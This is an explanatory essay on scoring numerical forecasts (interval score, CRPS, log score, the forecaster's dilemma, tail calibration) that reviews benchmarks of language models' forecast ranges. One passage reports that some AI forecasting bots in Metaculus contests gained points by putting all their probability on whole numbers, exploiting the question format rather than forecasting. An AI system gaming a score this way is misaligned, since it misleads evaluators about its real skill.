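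Testers who collect only a few quantiles have to approximate the CRPS. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that a weighted average of interval scores approaches the CRPS as the number of intervals grows. But if a model gives only a p10, p50 and p90, the score cannot reflect how far beyond the p90 the model's forecast extends.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is −log f(y), where f(y) is the forecast's probability density at the actual outcome, so it depends on no other part of the forecast. Suppose two forecasters each gave a 10% chance to exactly 20 cases, and 20 occurred. One had split the remaining 90% equally between 19 and 21, while the other had put it all on 1,000. For counts, the log score uses the probability itself, so both score 2.3, but their CRPS values are 0.4 and 794. The log score is also infinite if a forecaster gave no probability to what happened,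 whereas the CRPS stays finite.

### Two forecasters with the same coverage

These scores can distinguish between the two forecasters who faced calm and wild questions. The outcomes are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for calm questions and 10 for wild ones. This time both forecasters give 90% ranges. Forecaster A, who can tell the questions apart, gives narrow ranges for calm questions and wide ranges for wild ones, while Forecaster B gives ±12.8 every time.

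| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Range on calm questions | ±1.64 | ±12.8 |
| Range on wild questions | ±16.4 | ±12.8 |
| Coverage on calm questions | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Coverage on wild questions | 90% | 80% |
| Overall coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Mean interval score, calm | 4.1 | 25.6 |
| Mean interval score, wild | 41.3 | 44.6 |
| Overall mean interval score | 22.7 | 35.1 |

On a calm question, the width of A's range adds 3.3 to its score. A misses one time in ten, by 0.42 on average, which adds 0.1 × 0.42 × 20, or about 0.8. On a wild question, both of A's penalties are ten times larger. The width of B's range adds 25.6 on every question. B almost never misses on calm questions, but it misses a fifth of the wild outcomes, by 4.7 on average, which adds about 19 to its score on wild questions.

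No fixed range has a better expected score than B's, so the difference of 12.4 is the value, on this score, of knowing which questions are wild. If both forecasters report whole distributions, A also has the better CRPS, at 3.10 compared with 3.56 for B. That gap is proportionally smaller because the CRPS includes the quantiles near the median, where the two forecasters nearly agree.

Checking coverage by group would also expose B, but only if the tester can tell calm questions from wild ones. Sorting the questions by forecast width would not help, since B gives every forecast the same width.

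Gneiting and Raftery ran a similar comparison on a simulated series whose volatility depended on its latest value. They made 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods, and each method's coverage was within 0.1 percentage points of the intended 95%. One method used the true distribution at each step. Another gave intervals of the same width throughout. The third used the narrowest intervals, on average, that would still reach 95% overall. It did this by giving up coverage in the hardest cases, and its interval shrank to a single point when volatility was highest. Its average width was 3.79, compared with 4.00 for the true distribution and 5.45 for the fixed-width method. But its interval score was 11% worse than the true distribution's, and the fixed-width method's was 68% worse.

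If a tester checks only overall coverage and average width, the method that scores best may give its narrowest ranges for the questions that need the widest ones.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A mean score can be poor because the forecaster knows little or because she states what she knows badly. To separate the two, meteorologists split it into three parts:

mean score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

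Uncertainty is the score a forecaster gets by giving the overall distribution of outcomes every time, as B does. Resolution is how much the forecasts would improve on that score if they were perfectly recalibrated. Miscalibration is how much worse they score without that recalibration. Meteorologists often call miscalibration "reliability", which can confuse newcomers because a high value means the forecasts are unreliable.

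Forecaster C shows why the split is useful. Like A, she knows which questions are unpredictable, but her ranges, ±0.82 and ±8.2, are half as wide as they should be.

| Forecaster | Coverage | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 | 12.4 | 35.1 | 22.7 |
| B | 90% | 0 | 0 | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| C | 59% | 11.8 | 12.4 | 35.1 | 34.5 |

C's 90% ranges miss four outcomes in ten, yet she scores slightly better than B. Her error is also much easier to correct, because doubling the width of all her ranges would make them match A's, while widening all of B's ranges would not help. The poor coverage that Qin and Andriushchenko found in language models is therefore compatible with good knowledge of which questions are hard. It could also come from models that lack this knowledge and give narrow ranges for every question.

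The uncertainty term is the score of a forecaster who knows only how outcomes vary across the whole set. The predictability floor is lower than this by the most resolution anyone could achieve with the information and budget available. For the calm and wild questions, the floor is 22.7, because nothing except a question's group helps to predict its outcome.

The split is harder to estimate than these examples suggest. It depends on how outcomes vary among questions with the same forecast, but a model that answers 1,000 questions may never give the same forecast twice. Testers then have to group similar forecasts or fit a statistical model, and their choices affect the estimate.

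Resolution also includes knowledge unrelated to predictability. A model that correctly puts greater Montréal's population in the millions and a village's in the hundreds will get high resolution on population questions, even if its ranges are equally wide in percentage terms. In the calm and wild example, every distribution is centred at zero, so all the resolution comes from width. With real questions, a tester could keep the model's medians but give every range the same percentage width. If the model's own ranges scored no better than these, varying their width did not help. To be fair to a forecaster like C, the tester should first stretch or shrink all the model's ranges by the single factor that gives them the best score.

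### Easy questions and large numbers

Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores from different sets of questions, because some sets are easier to predict. A forecaster given only the calm questions could average 4.1, while one given only the wild questions could average 41.3, although neither could have done better.

Meteorologists try to allow for this with skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would make. With B as the reference, A's skill is (35.1 − 22.7)/35.1, or 0.35. She makes the best possible use of everything anyone could know, but a skill of 1 would require knowing each outcome in advance. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, the gain from reporting probabilities the forecaster doesn't believe becomes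 negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

Another problem is that interval scores depend on the size of the numbers being predicted. The range for Montréal's population is 440,000 people wide, while the range for Ebola cases is 34,000 wide. If both outcomes fall inside their ranges and a tester averages the two scores, Montréal counts for thirteen times as much, even though it is a much easier question. The CRPS has the same problem. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* notes that it tends to give most weight to large places and epidemic peaks.

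Questions with widely scattered outcomes can dominate the mean score even when all the quantities are of similar size. Waghmare and Ziegel cite work by Bolin and Wallin showing that the CRPS gives such questions too much weight, and the interval score does the same. Doubling A's ranges on the calm questions would raise her mean score from 22.7 to only 23.9, while doubling them on the wild questions would raise it to 35.0. Her score therefore depends little on whether she narrows her ranges on predictable questions, which is half of width adaptation.

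A common remedy is to take logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring, which makes the score depend on ratios instead of differences. Qin and Andriushchenko did this with the interval score so that questions about large quantities would not dominate. On that scale, the Montréal range has a width of 0.09 and the Ebola range a width of 1.14. The score stays proper because the logarithm preserves the order of values and is applied to both forecasts and outcomes.

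But taking logarithms can change which forecaster wins. Suppose a country ends up with 100,000 cases and a small region with 100. One forecaster predicts 90,000 and 300, and another predicts 80,000 and 110. For single-number forecasts, the CRPS is the absolute error, so the first forecaster wins with a total error of 10,200 against 20,010. In natural logarithms the totals are 1.20 and 0.32, so the second wins.

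Neither ranking is wrong. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* argues for transforming the numbers, partly because raw scores give little weight to predicting an upswing while cases are still few. It also reports that Bracher and colleagues disagree, because they think the largest outbreaks should count most. A ministry ordering treatment beds, for example, needs to know how many beds it might be short, whatever the percentage. Logarithms also treat predictions that are ten times too high and ten times too low as equally bad, whereas the raw errors would be 9,000 and 900 if the true count were 1,000. A test that uses logarithms therefore penalizes overshooting much less than one that uses raw counts.

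If a quantity has an infinite mean, its expected raw CRPS is infinite too, even for an honest forecaster, because once an outcome is far above the forecast, each further unit adds almost one unit to the score. An example is a quantity whose chance of exceeding any value y above 1 is 1/y. Any real test will still produce a finite average score, but that average may never converge as the tester adds questions. The natural logarithm of the quantity in the example has a mean of 1, so scoring logarithms removes the problem.

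### When proper scores disagree

A forecaster who reports the true distributions will win in the long run under every strictly proper score. Real forecasters are imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

In the air-pressure forecasts, for example, Gneiting and Raftery got the best CRPS by multiplying the spread by 1.62 and the best log score by multiplying it by 2.41. The two scores would therefore rank a forecaster who used the smaller factor and one who used the larger factor in opposite orders. With a normal distribution, the log score's penalty grows with the square of the miss, while the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to it, so a few large misses make the log score favor wider forecasts.

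The forecasting platform Metaculus combines its users' forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median that favours recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records and then makes the result more extreme. Over 88 questions about AI with numerical answers, the Community Prediction did better on both scores, but by different margins. Its mean CRPS, where lower is better, was 0.096 against 0.103, which is close to a tie. It had a clearer lead on the log score, 0.969 to 0.842, which Metaculus defines so that higher is better. Metaculus staff thought the gap was wider mainly because the log score penalises overconfidence more heavily, and making the forecasts more extreme had made them more overconfident.

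Two scores are also likely to conflict when one covers the whole range of outcomes and the other covers a single threshold. A Brier score for "Will there be more than 20,000 cases?" doesn't depend on whether the forecaster's p90 was 50,000 or 5 million. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that CRPS and single-threshold Brier scores for the same forecasts led to opposite conclusions about whether more capable language models forecast better. Before seeing the results, a tester should therefore choose a score that suits the decision at stake.

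### Rare extremes

Average scores are a poor test of how well a forecaster accounts for the most extreme outcomes. Suppose that 999 outcomes in 1,000 come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the remaining one comes from a distribution with a standard deviation of 100. A forecaster who reports this mixture has an expected CRPS of 0.64. One who leaves out the rare case has an expected score only about 0.00002 worse.

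The log score would penalise that omission heavily, raising the expected score from about 1.4 to 6.4. But a set of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of containing no such case, and then the omission would go unnoticed. A forecaster who makes the opposite error, including the rare case when it can't happen, loses only about 0.001 on the log score.

Every proper score has a weakness of this kind. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that a forecast's expected score can be arbitrarily close to the best possible even when its tail is very different from the true one. Their proof builds a forecast by mixing a small share of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true distribution. As that share shrinks, the expected score approaches the best possible, but however small the share, the heavier tail still determines the forecast's probabilities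 for sufficiently extreme values.

Testers who care most about large outcomes can use a threshold-weighted CRPS:

∫ w(x) [F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx.

The weight w(x) could be 1 above 50,000 Ebola cases and 0 below. The score would then depend only on the probabilities that a forecaster gave to counts above 50,000. It would still include every forecast, even those for outbreaks that ended at 20,000 cases, so it would remain proper. But Brehmer and Strokorb's result also applies to weighted scores. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, also found that weighting often failed to help. In significance tests to tell a normal distribution from a heavier-tailed one, the ordinary log score generally did at least as well as the weighted scores.

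Another partial answer is to check calibration in the tail directly, an approach that *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) develops. The tester checks whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often, and by as much, as the forecasts implied. This can reveal a forecast tail that is too thin or too heavy, but only if there are enough extreme outcomes. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) likewise notes that scoring forecasts of rare events can take large samples, even when a suitable score exists.

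Lerch and colleagues show that judging forecasters only on cases that turned out extreme makes honest forecasters look bad, a problem they call the forecaster's dilemma. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a centre with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. One forecaster knew the centre and used it correctly. Another knew only the long-run distribution. A third, the "extremist", knew the centre but always added 2.5 to it.

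| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the centre | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Knows only the long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on the highest 5% of outcomes. A forecaster who knows that only disasters will count does best by always predicting disaster. The weighted score ranks the three forecasters correctly, though the top two score almost the same. The dilemma is most serious when outcomes are hard to predict. If the centre had determined nearly all of the outcome, the honest forecaster would have scored best on the extreme cases too.

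Lerch and colleagues found the same habit in public life. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, journalists attributed superior foresight to the economists who had predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. They had given no warning of it. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

A test of language models would repeat the mistake if it used only epidemics that grew rapidly or only markets that crashed, because models that always predicted rapid growth or a crash would score best. Testers can safely group questions by the forecasts or by features known beforehand, such as whether a question concerns an epidemic or a city's population.

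Outcomes can also affect a test of width adaptation in a less obvious way. Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width of each interval and its error by the true value. An unexpectedly low outcome raises both ratios, so they can appear correlated even for a forecaster whose ranges all have the same percentage width. Dividing by the forecaster's median instead would avoid this.

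## Whether language models widen their ranges on harder questions

By late 2026, AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters in public contests. In ForecastBench, one of the main contests, the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still found a modest lead for the superforecasters (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). By July 2026 the lead had gone. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. On questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters'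 median forecast.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' work, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists this weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

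ForecastBench asks for the probabilities of events, according to Epoch AI's description, so like any single-threshold score, it tests the width of a forecast only indirectly. The Institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026, which would test width directly.

Metaculus's forecasting contests include numeric questions, on which each competitor submits a whole distribution and loses points if it is too narrow or too wide. From January to April 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters (the Pros) competed against the ten best AI forecasting programs (the bots) on 99 questions: 63 yes-or-no, 9 multiple-choice and 27 numeric, such as the average US gasoline price in April. Metaculus found that the Pros led by 1.25 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean they gave the actual outcome about 1% more probability than the bots did. Chance could easily explain such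 a small lead. The Pros had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they led by only 0.26 points in the summer contest.

These results suggest that the bots' numerical forecasts aren't terrible, but 27 questions are too few to show much about the width of their ranges. The results also leave out the worst forecasts, because Metaculus's software rejects any numeric forecast that puts almost no probability inside the question's allowed range. Some bot makers have gained points by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which reflects knowledge of the question's format rather than of the future. Metaculus now converts such questions to a type where this trick doesn't help.

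de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August, including first. He works with Preseen, a company that makes one of these agents, and compares the results to exhibition matches. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considered AI equal or superior to top humans on traditional forecasting questions. He thought the open problem was how far that success would carry over to other kinds.

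### Ranges for 1,000 quantities

Qin and Andriushchenko's QuantSightBench (April 2026) directly tests numerical ranges. They used software to write questions from news articles, then kept 1,000 that had numerical answers. About a quarter concern business, finance and technology, and only 7% concern science, health and the environment. In the main test, models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 any number of times before giving a 90% range.

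| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. But models with higher coverage did not always have better interval scores. For example, GPT-5.1 missed slightly more outcomes than GPT-5.4 but had a clearly better score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide ranges and still missed almost a third of the outcomes, partly because it put the ranges in the wrong place.

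Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. The models widened their ranges when asked for more certainty, but not by enough, and the shortfall was greatest at 95%. When the prompt didn't name a level, coverage fell, and the interval score worsened more than that fall suggests, by over 50% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Naming a level made the ranges wider, but it reduced the score's penalties for misses by far more than it increased the width.

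Giving models more time to reason usually helped. With background information but no search, Claude Opus 4.5 raised its coverage from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, and its interval score also improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained two or three points. GPT-5.1 peaked at 78% at medium effort, though differences of one or two points on 1,000 questions may be due to chance. Its coverage at every effort level was above the 74.6% it reached with search, so reading more news does not reliably make a model's ranges better calibrated.

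### Width and error

Qin and Andriushchenko plotted the width of models' ranges against their errors and found that wider ranges went with larger errors. They take this as a sign that models adjust their ranges to difficulty, though far from perfectly. But their way of measuring width and error would produce much of this pattern by itself. The calculations below are not in their paper.

They measured error from the midpoint of the range, even though their prompt also asked for a median. Suppose a model gives a range of 1 to 1,000 with a median of 30, and the true answer is 30. The median is exactly right, but the midpoint is 500.5, so its error is counted as nearly 16 times the true value. The range's width is 33 times the true value, so the result appears on the plot as a very wide range with a very large error. More generally, an outcome inside a range can't be further from the midpoint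 than half the range's width. Most outcomes fell inside the range, and for those a large error was possible only if the range was wide.

Dividing by the true answer creates a similar pattern, as explained in the discussion of scoring rules. In the table, a forecaster gives a range of 10 to 90 on every question.

| True answer | Width divided by true answer | Midpoint error divided by true answer |
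|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Her widest relative ranges go with her largest relative errors, even though she has not adapted her ranges to the question. A rising trend on this plot is therefore weak evidence that the models adapted theirs, though they may well have. The benchmark's own data would allow a fairer test. One could divide the top of each range by the bottom and compare that ratio with how many times too high or too low the median was, since a large value of one measure does not automatically make the other large.

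Qin and Andriushchenko also conclude that models struggle with large quantities, because coverage was above 80% for most models when the true answer lay between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it exceeded 100,000. But sorting questions by their answers selects on the outcome, as in the forecaster's dilemma, and this can lower coverage even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. For example, she might give a median of 50,000 and a 90% range from about 16,000 to 158,000 on every question, with outcomes whose logarithms follow a normal distribution. About 16% of outcomes would exceed 100,000 and 5% would exceed the top of her range, so her coverage among outcomes over 100,000 would be only 69%.

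That can't explain the whole decline, because the rough size of many quantities is obvious in advance. For example, Montréal clearly has more than 100,000 people. Mistakes with units could also contribute. If a model answers in thousands when the answer should be in single units, it will miss by a factor of about 1,000, which adds roughly 138 to its score on that question. One such mistake in ten answers would raise the average by about 14, and the worst average for any model on very large quantities was 23.7.

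The paper's best evidence on whether models widen their ranges comes from the number of searches. A model decides whether to search again before it gives its range, so grouping questions by number of searches does not select on the outcome. When models stopped after one round of searching, about 86% of outcomes fell inside their ranges. That share fell with each additional round, to 65% after five. Qin and Andriushchenko think the questions that took more searching were harder, which seems likely. If models had widened their ranges enough to match the added difficulty, the share would have stayed level. The figures pool all the models, so some of the fall could come from weaker models searching more often. Still, the results suggest that models widen their ranges too little on the questions where they have the most trouble finding an answer.

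Even if a model adjusted its ranges perfectly to the difficulty of this benchmark's questions, that might not reflect knowledge of which ones are inherently unpredictable. One of the paper's three sample questions asks how many deaths from the crash of Air India Flight 171 officials would have confirmed by October 2025. The crash happened in June, and newspapers had reported the total of 260 well before the end of August. Another asks how much climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide by 2035, which they settled in November 2024. A model can give a very narrow range for either question if it finds the right article, and should give a wide one if it doesn't. The prompt told models to give "wide intervals" if their searches found nothing relevant. A model could follow that instruction without distinguishing an unpredictable answer from one it had failed to find.

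### Ranges for facts that models don't know

Two other tests use questions that are not about the future. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok, on 500 Fermi questions, which call for a rough estimate from a few known facts. The questions came from the Science Olympiad, a US school competition. A typical question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the answer is a power of ten. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the official answer only about 65% of the time.

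Asking GPT-4o-mini for more certainty hardly changed how often its ranges contained the true answer. They did so 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. The newer models in QuantSightBench at least widened their ranges when asked for more certainty.

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain the flat line. In their hypothesis, a model has inferred a full distribution for the answer, but bases each response on a randomly placed slice of it, as if that slice were the whole distribution. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% range covers only 90% of that 65%. Coverage at the three levels would then be 59%, 62% and 64%. GPT-4o-mini's figures are consistent with this, given a margin of error of about four points each, but they would fit equally well if the level in the prompt had no effect on its ranges.

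Under this hypothesis, the slice falls in a different place each time, so a possible remedy is to ask the same question many times, then take an unusually low value from the lower ends of the resulting ranges and an unusually high one from the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that, if their hypothesis holds, this recovers the range the model would give from its full distribution, though that distribution might still be wrong about the world.

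Ranges built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities were much less overconfident than the ranges it stated. When Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the probabilities of different powers of ten, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90%. The interval score improved at the two higher confidence levels but got worse at the 90% confidence level. One reason may be that they included every number between the lowest and highest candidates, so one stray candidate could make a range much wider.

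They also corrected the stated ranges using 500 other questions with known answers. This brought coverage close to the intended level and cut the average interval score by 59% for 99% ranges. However, the correction adds the same number of powers of ten to both ends of every range, so it doesn't widen ranges more for harder questions.

Some of the misses may come from errors in the answer key. The official answer to the pennies question is 10¹³, but Pennsylvania covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny about 2.9 square centimetres, so covering the state would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ pennies, roughly forty times as many. A model that calculated correctly and gave a narrow range would be marked wrong. Errors of this size can't account for most of the shortfall, though. The penalty at the 99% level is 200 points for each power of ten by which a range misses, and GPT-4o-mini's average score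 was 238, so the answers it missed must have been about three powers of ten outside its ranges on average.

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda and colleagues asked language models to estimate 178 real statistics that probably don't appear in any published text, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. They calculated the statistics from a US health survey, the company database PitchBook and job advertisements on Glassdoor. The models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates made from five records picked at random from the same data.

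The results behind that average varied widely by subject. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than an estimate from five records on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the company statistics and 37% of the job statistics. Compared with an estimate from thirty records, it was closer on only 38% of the health statistics and 9% of the job statistics, but still on 51% of the company statistics. A few enormous investments can dominate the average funding of a group of companies, which is probably why thirty randomly chosen companies were no harder to beat than five.

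The link between confidence and accuracy also varied by subject. Renda and colleagues ranked each model's forecasts by spread and by error, and compared the two rankings. A wider distribution was a good sign of a larger error on health questions, but not a reliable one on questions about companies and jobs. For company statistics, the models were consistently more confident and less accurate than an estimate from five records. Changing the system prompt, the temperature or the way of asking for a distribution made little difference.

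The prompt told models to express uncertainty about the average for the whole group, "not the variation across individual observations", so this result isn't evidence that they fail to account for how variable company funding is. People's weights vary a great deal, but their average can be known to within a kilogram, and a model that has learned that average should give a narrow distribution. *OPENESTIMATE* and the Fermi questions therefore both test epistemic uncertainty, which the right records or a calculator could almost eliminate. A model might do well on both tests and still give equally wide ranges for next year's population and next year's epidemic. Another might be imprecise about mercury and body weight but still treat epidemics as harder to forecast than populations.

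The age of the models also limits what these two tests show. Renda and colleagues used GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, two Llama 3 models and Qwen3-235B, all from 2025 or earlier. Models that could reason before answering tended to be better calibrated, and reasoning has since improved a lot. QuantSightBench covers newer models but none released after April 2026.

### Confidence on yes-or-no questions

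On a yes-or-no question, the closest equivalent of a wide range is a probability near 50%. A forecaster who knows which questions are unpredictable should say 50% or 60% on those and 95% only on others. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, that closed in October and November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's stated probabilities differed from how often the events happened by 12 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2 did the most reasoning but had the largest gap, at almost 40 points.

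That last result is probably wrong. Nel had asked each model for an answer and for the probability that the outcome would be "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability of 50% or more on 299 of the 300 questions. Apparently it reported how sure it was of its own answer instead. If it answered "no" and gave "95" to mean it was nearly certain of "no", the scoring treated it as nearly certain of "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 have the same mismatch to a smaller degree. Only Claude Opus 4.5 used the scale roughly as intended, with 191 "no" answers and 177 probabilities below 50%. The ranking therefore partly reflects which models followed the instructions.

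GPT-5.2 looks better, though still overconfident, if its numbers are read as confidence in its own answers. Its confidence averaged 80%, but only 65% of its answers were right. When its confidence was above 90%, 28% of its answers were wrong. Its confidence also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones very well. It averaged 77% for wrong answers and about 82% for right ones, the latter calculated from Nel's tables. If accuracy had risen point for point with confidence, that gap would have been about nine points instead of five.

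Nel concluded that more reasoning makes calibration worse. The problem with GPT-5.2's numbers is one reason to doubt this, and two other results suggest the opposite. Metaculus entered eight models in the spring contest twice each, once with normal reasoning and once with higher reasoning, and the higher-reasoning version scored better in every pair. More reasoning also improved coverage for most of the models in QuantSightBench.

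In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) compared models' accuracy across subjects. They gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 yes-or-no questions in each of six categories. Without news articles, GPT-5 was right on 84% of the geopolitical questions but only 52% of those about sport or entertainment. Adding news improved accuracy on finance but sometimes reduced it elsewhere, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 68% to 40% on entertainment.

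If the models knew which categories were hard, their confidence should fall along with their accuracy. Karkar and Chopra collected confidence figures, but these are unreliable for the same reason as Nel's. In one example, a model answered "no" with a confidence of 0.34, which must be the probability of "yes". In another, a model answered "no" with 0.85, which must be its confidence in "no". GPT-4.1's Brier score on geopolitics confirms that the figures mix these two measures. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, so its score would have been no worse than 0.34 if its probabilities had matched its answers, but the published score is 0.40.

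In one of Karkar and Chopra's cases, a model was asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025. Without news, it put the chance at 34%. After reading excited headlines about record highs, it raised this to 54% and answered "yes". The index finished below that level, and Karkar and Chopra call the second forecast overconfident. The headlines may have misled the model, but 54% expresses little confidence either way, so it isn't clear that the forecast was a mistake. A forecast near 50% can be the best anyone could give about where a share index will be in a few days.

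### How people compare

People's ranges are also too narrow. In an experiment published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard students for 98% ranges on quantities like those in almanacs. About four in ten of the true answers fell outside the students' ranges, when only one in fifty should have. Feedback on earlier answers reduced this to about one in five. As with the Fermi questions, the uncertainty came from missing knowledge, and the students' results resemble those of GPT-4o-mini.

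People also do badly at giving ranges for quantities that nobody can forecast closely. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of US stock market returns from senior financial executives over ten years. The executives gave 80% ranges, but the actual return fell inside them only 36% of the time. All the executives in each survey forecast the same return, so a few unusual years, including the crash of 2008, could have lowered that figure a lot. Even so, the executives followed markets for a living, and they could have worked out how widely stock returns vary from the long public record.

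None of these percentages can be compared directly with the 79% that Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved in QuantSightBench, because the questions and the stated confidence levels differ. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster suggested in the 1990s that people choose narrow ranges partly because wide ones give the listener little information. If someone asks when a friend will arrive, "between noon and midnight" is probably correct but not useful. Language models may have picked up the same habit because they learn from text that people wrote for one another.

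## Heavy-tailed and fast-growing quantities

A quantity has a heavy tail if values many times larger than the typical one are common enough to matter. Adult height has no such tail. If men's heights average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, a man at the 99th percentile is 191 cm tall, only about 1.1 times the median. Wealth, city sizes and insurance losses behave differently, and statisticians often describe them with a Pareto distribution, in which

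P(X > x) = (m/x)^a.

Here m is the smallest possible value, and the exponent a controls how quickly large values become rare. A share s of outcomes exceeds m × s^(−1/a). When a is 1.5, the median is 1.59m and the 99th percentile is 21.5m, or 13.6 times the median.

| Percentile | Height, relative to the median | Pareto quantity (exponent 1.5), relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.95 | 0.68 |
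| 90th | 1.05 | 2.9 |
| 99th | 1.09 | 13.6 |
| 99.9th | 1.12 | 63 |

The mean of this Pareto quantity is 1.9 times its median, and four in five outcomes are below it. Its variance is infinite, so a standard deviation calculated from past data keeps jumping as new extremes occur. Once the quantity has passed any level, however high, it has a 35% chance of reaching double that level. By contrast, only about 1% of men taller than 190 cm are taller than 200 cm.

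Growth can also produce lopsided outcomes. Cases that grow by 10% a week multiply by 6.7 in 20 weeks. They multiply by only 2.7 if the rate turns out to be 5%, but by 16 if it is 15%. The same error in the growth rate therefore changes the total much more when growth is faster than expected. Growth may also stop, as when an epidemic peaks or a government replaces its currency. The possible outcomes then form two clusters, one low and one very high, with little in between.

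### Whether models know the shape of a quantity

In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum tested whether people know how everyday quantities vary. They asked, for example, how much a film would earn in total, given its earnings so far. The best answer depends on the shape of the distribution. If film earnings followed the Pareto distribution above, and people were asked about each film at a random point in its earnings, the best median guess would be 1.3 times the earnings so far, whether those were $10 million or $100 million. Running times cluster around an average, so the best guess for a film's length stays near that average until the film has lasted almost that long. For most quantities, people's typical answers were close to the best ones.

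In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) looked for the same knowledge in GPT-4. They told the model a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again, and repeated this for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains. If a model combines each age with its background beliefs by the rules of probability, its answers eventually follow the distribution of lifespans those beliefs imply. They did this for lifespans, film earnings, poem lengths, pharaohs' reigns, film running times and cake baking times, and found distributions that broadly resembled those from similar experiments with people.

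The match is encouraging but loose, and it is measured against what people believe rather than the true frequencies. Film earnings took about 11 of the 12 rounds to settle, while lifespans took two, so the method had the fewest rounds to spare on a long-tailed quantity. A model can learn how long men live from many documents, but it may still misjudge a quantity whose distribution nobody has written down.

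Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, showed that a model can learn to infer the spread of an item's possible prices from its description. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to output 200 quantiles for the prices of Amazon products, used cars and boats. The trained model gave narrow distributions for standardised products and wider ones for items whose prices vary more. Before training, they used another model to remove listings with implausibly high or low prices, including about 100,000 from the Amazon data. People agreed with that model's judgements more than 94% of the time, but the filter may also have removed some genuine extremes.

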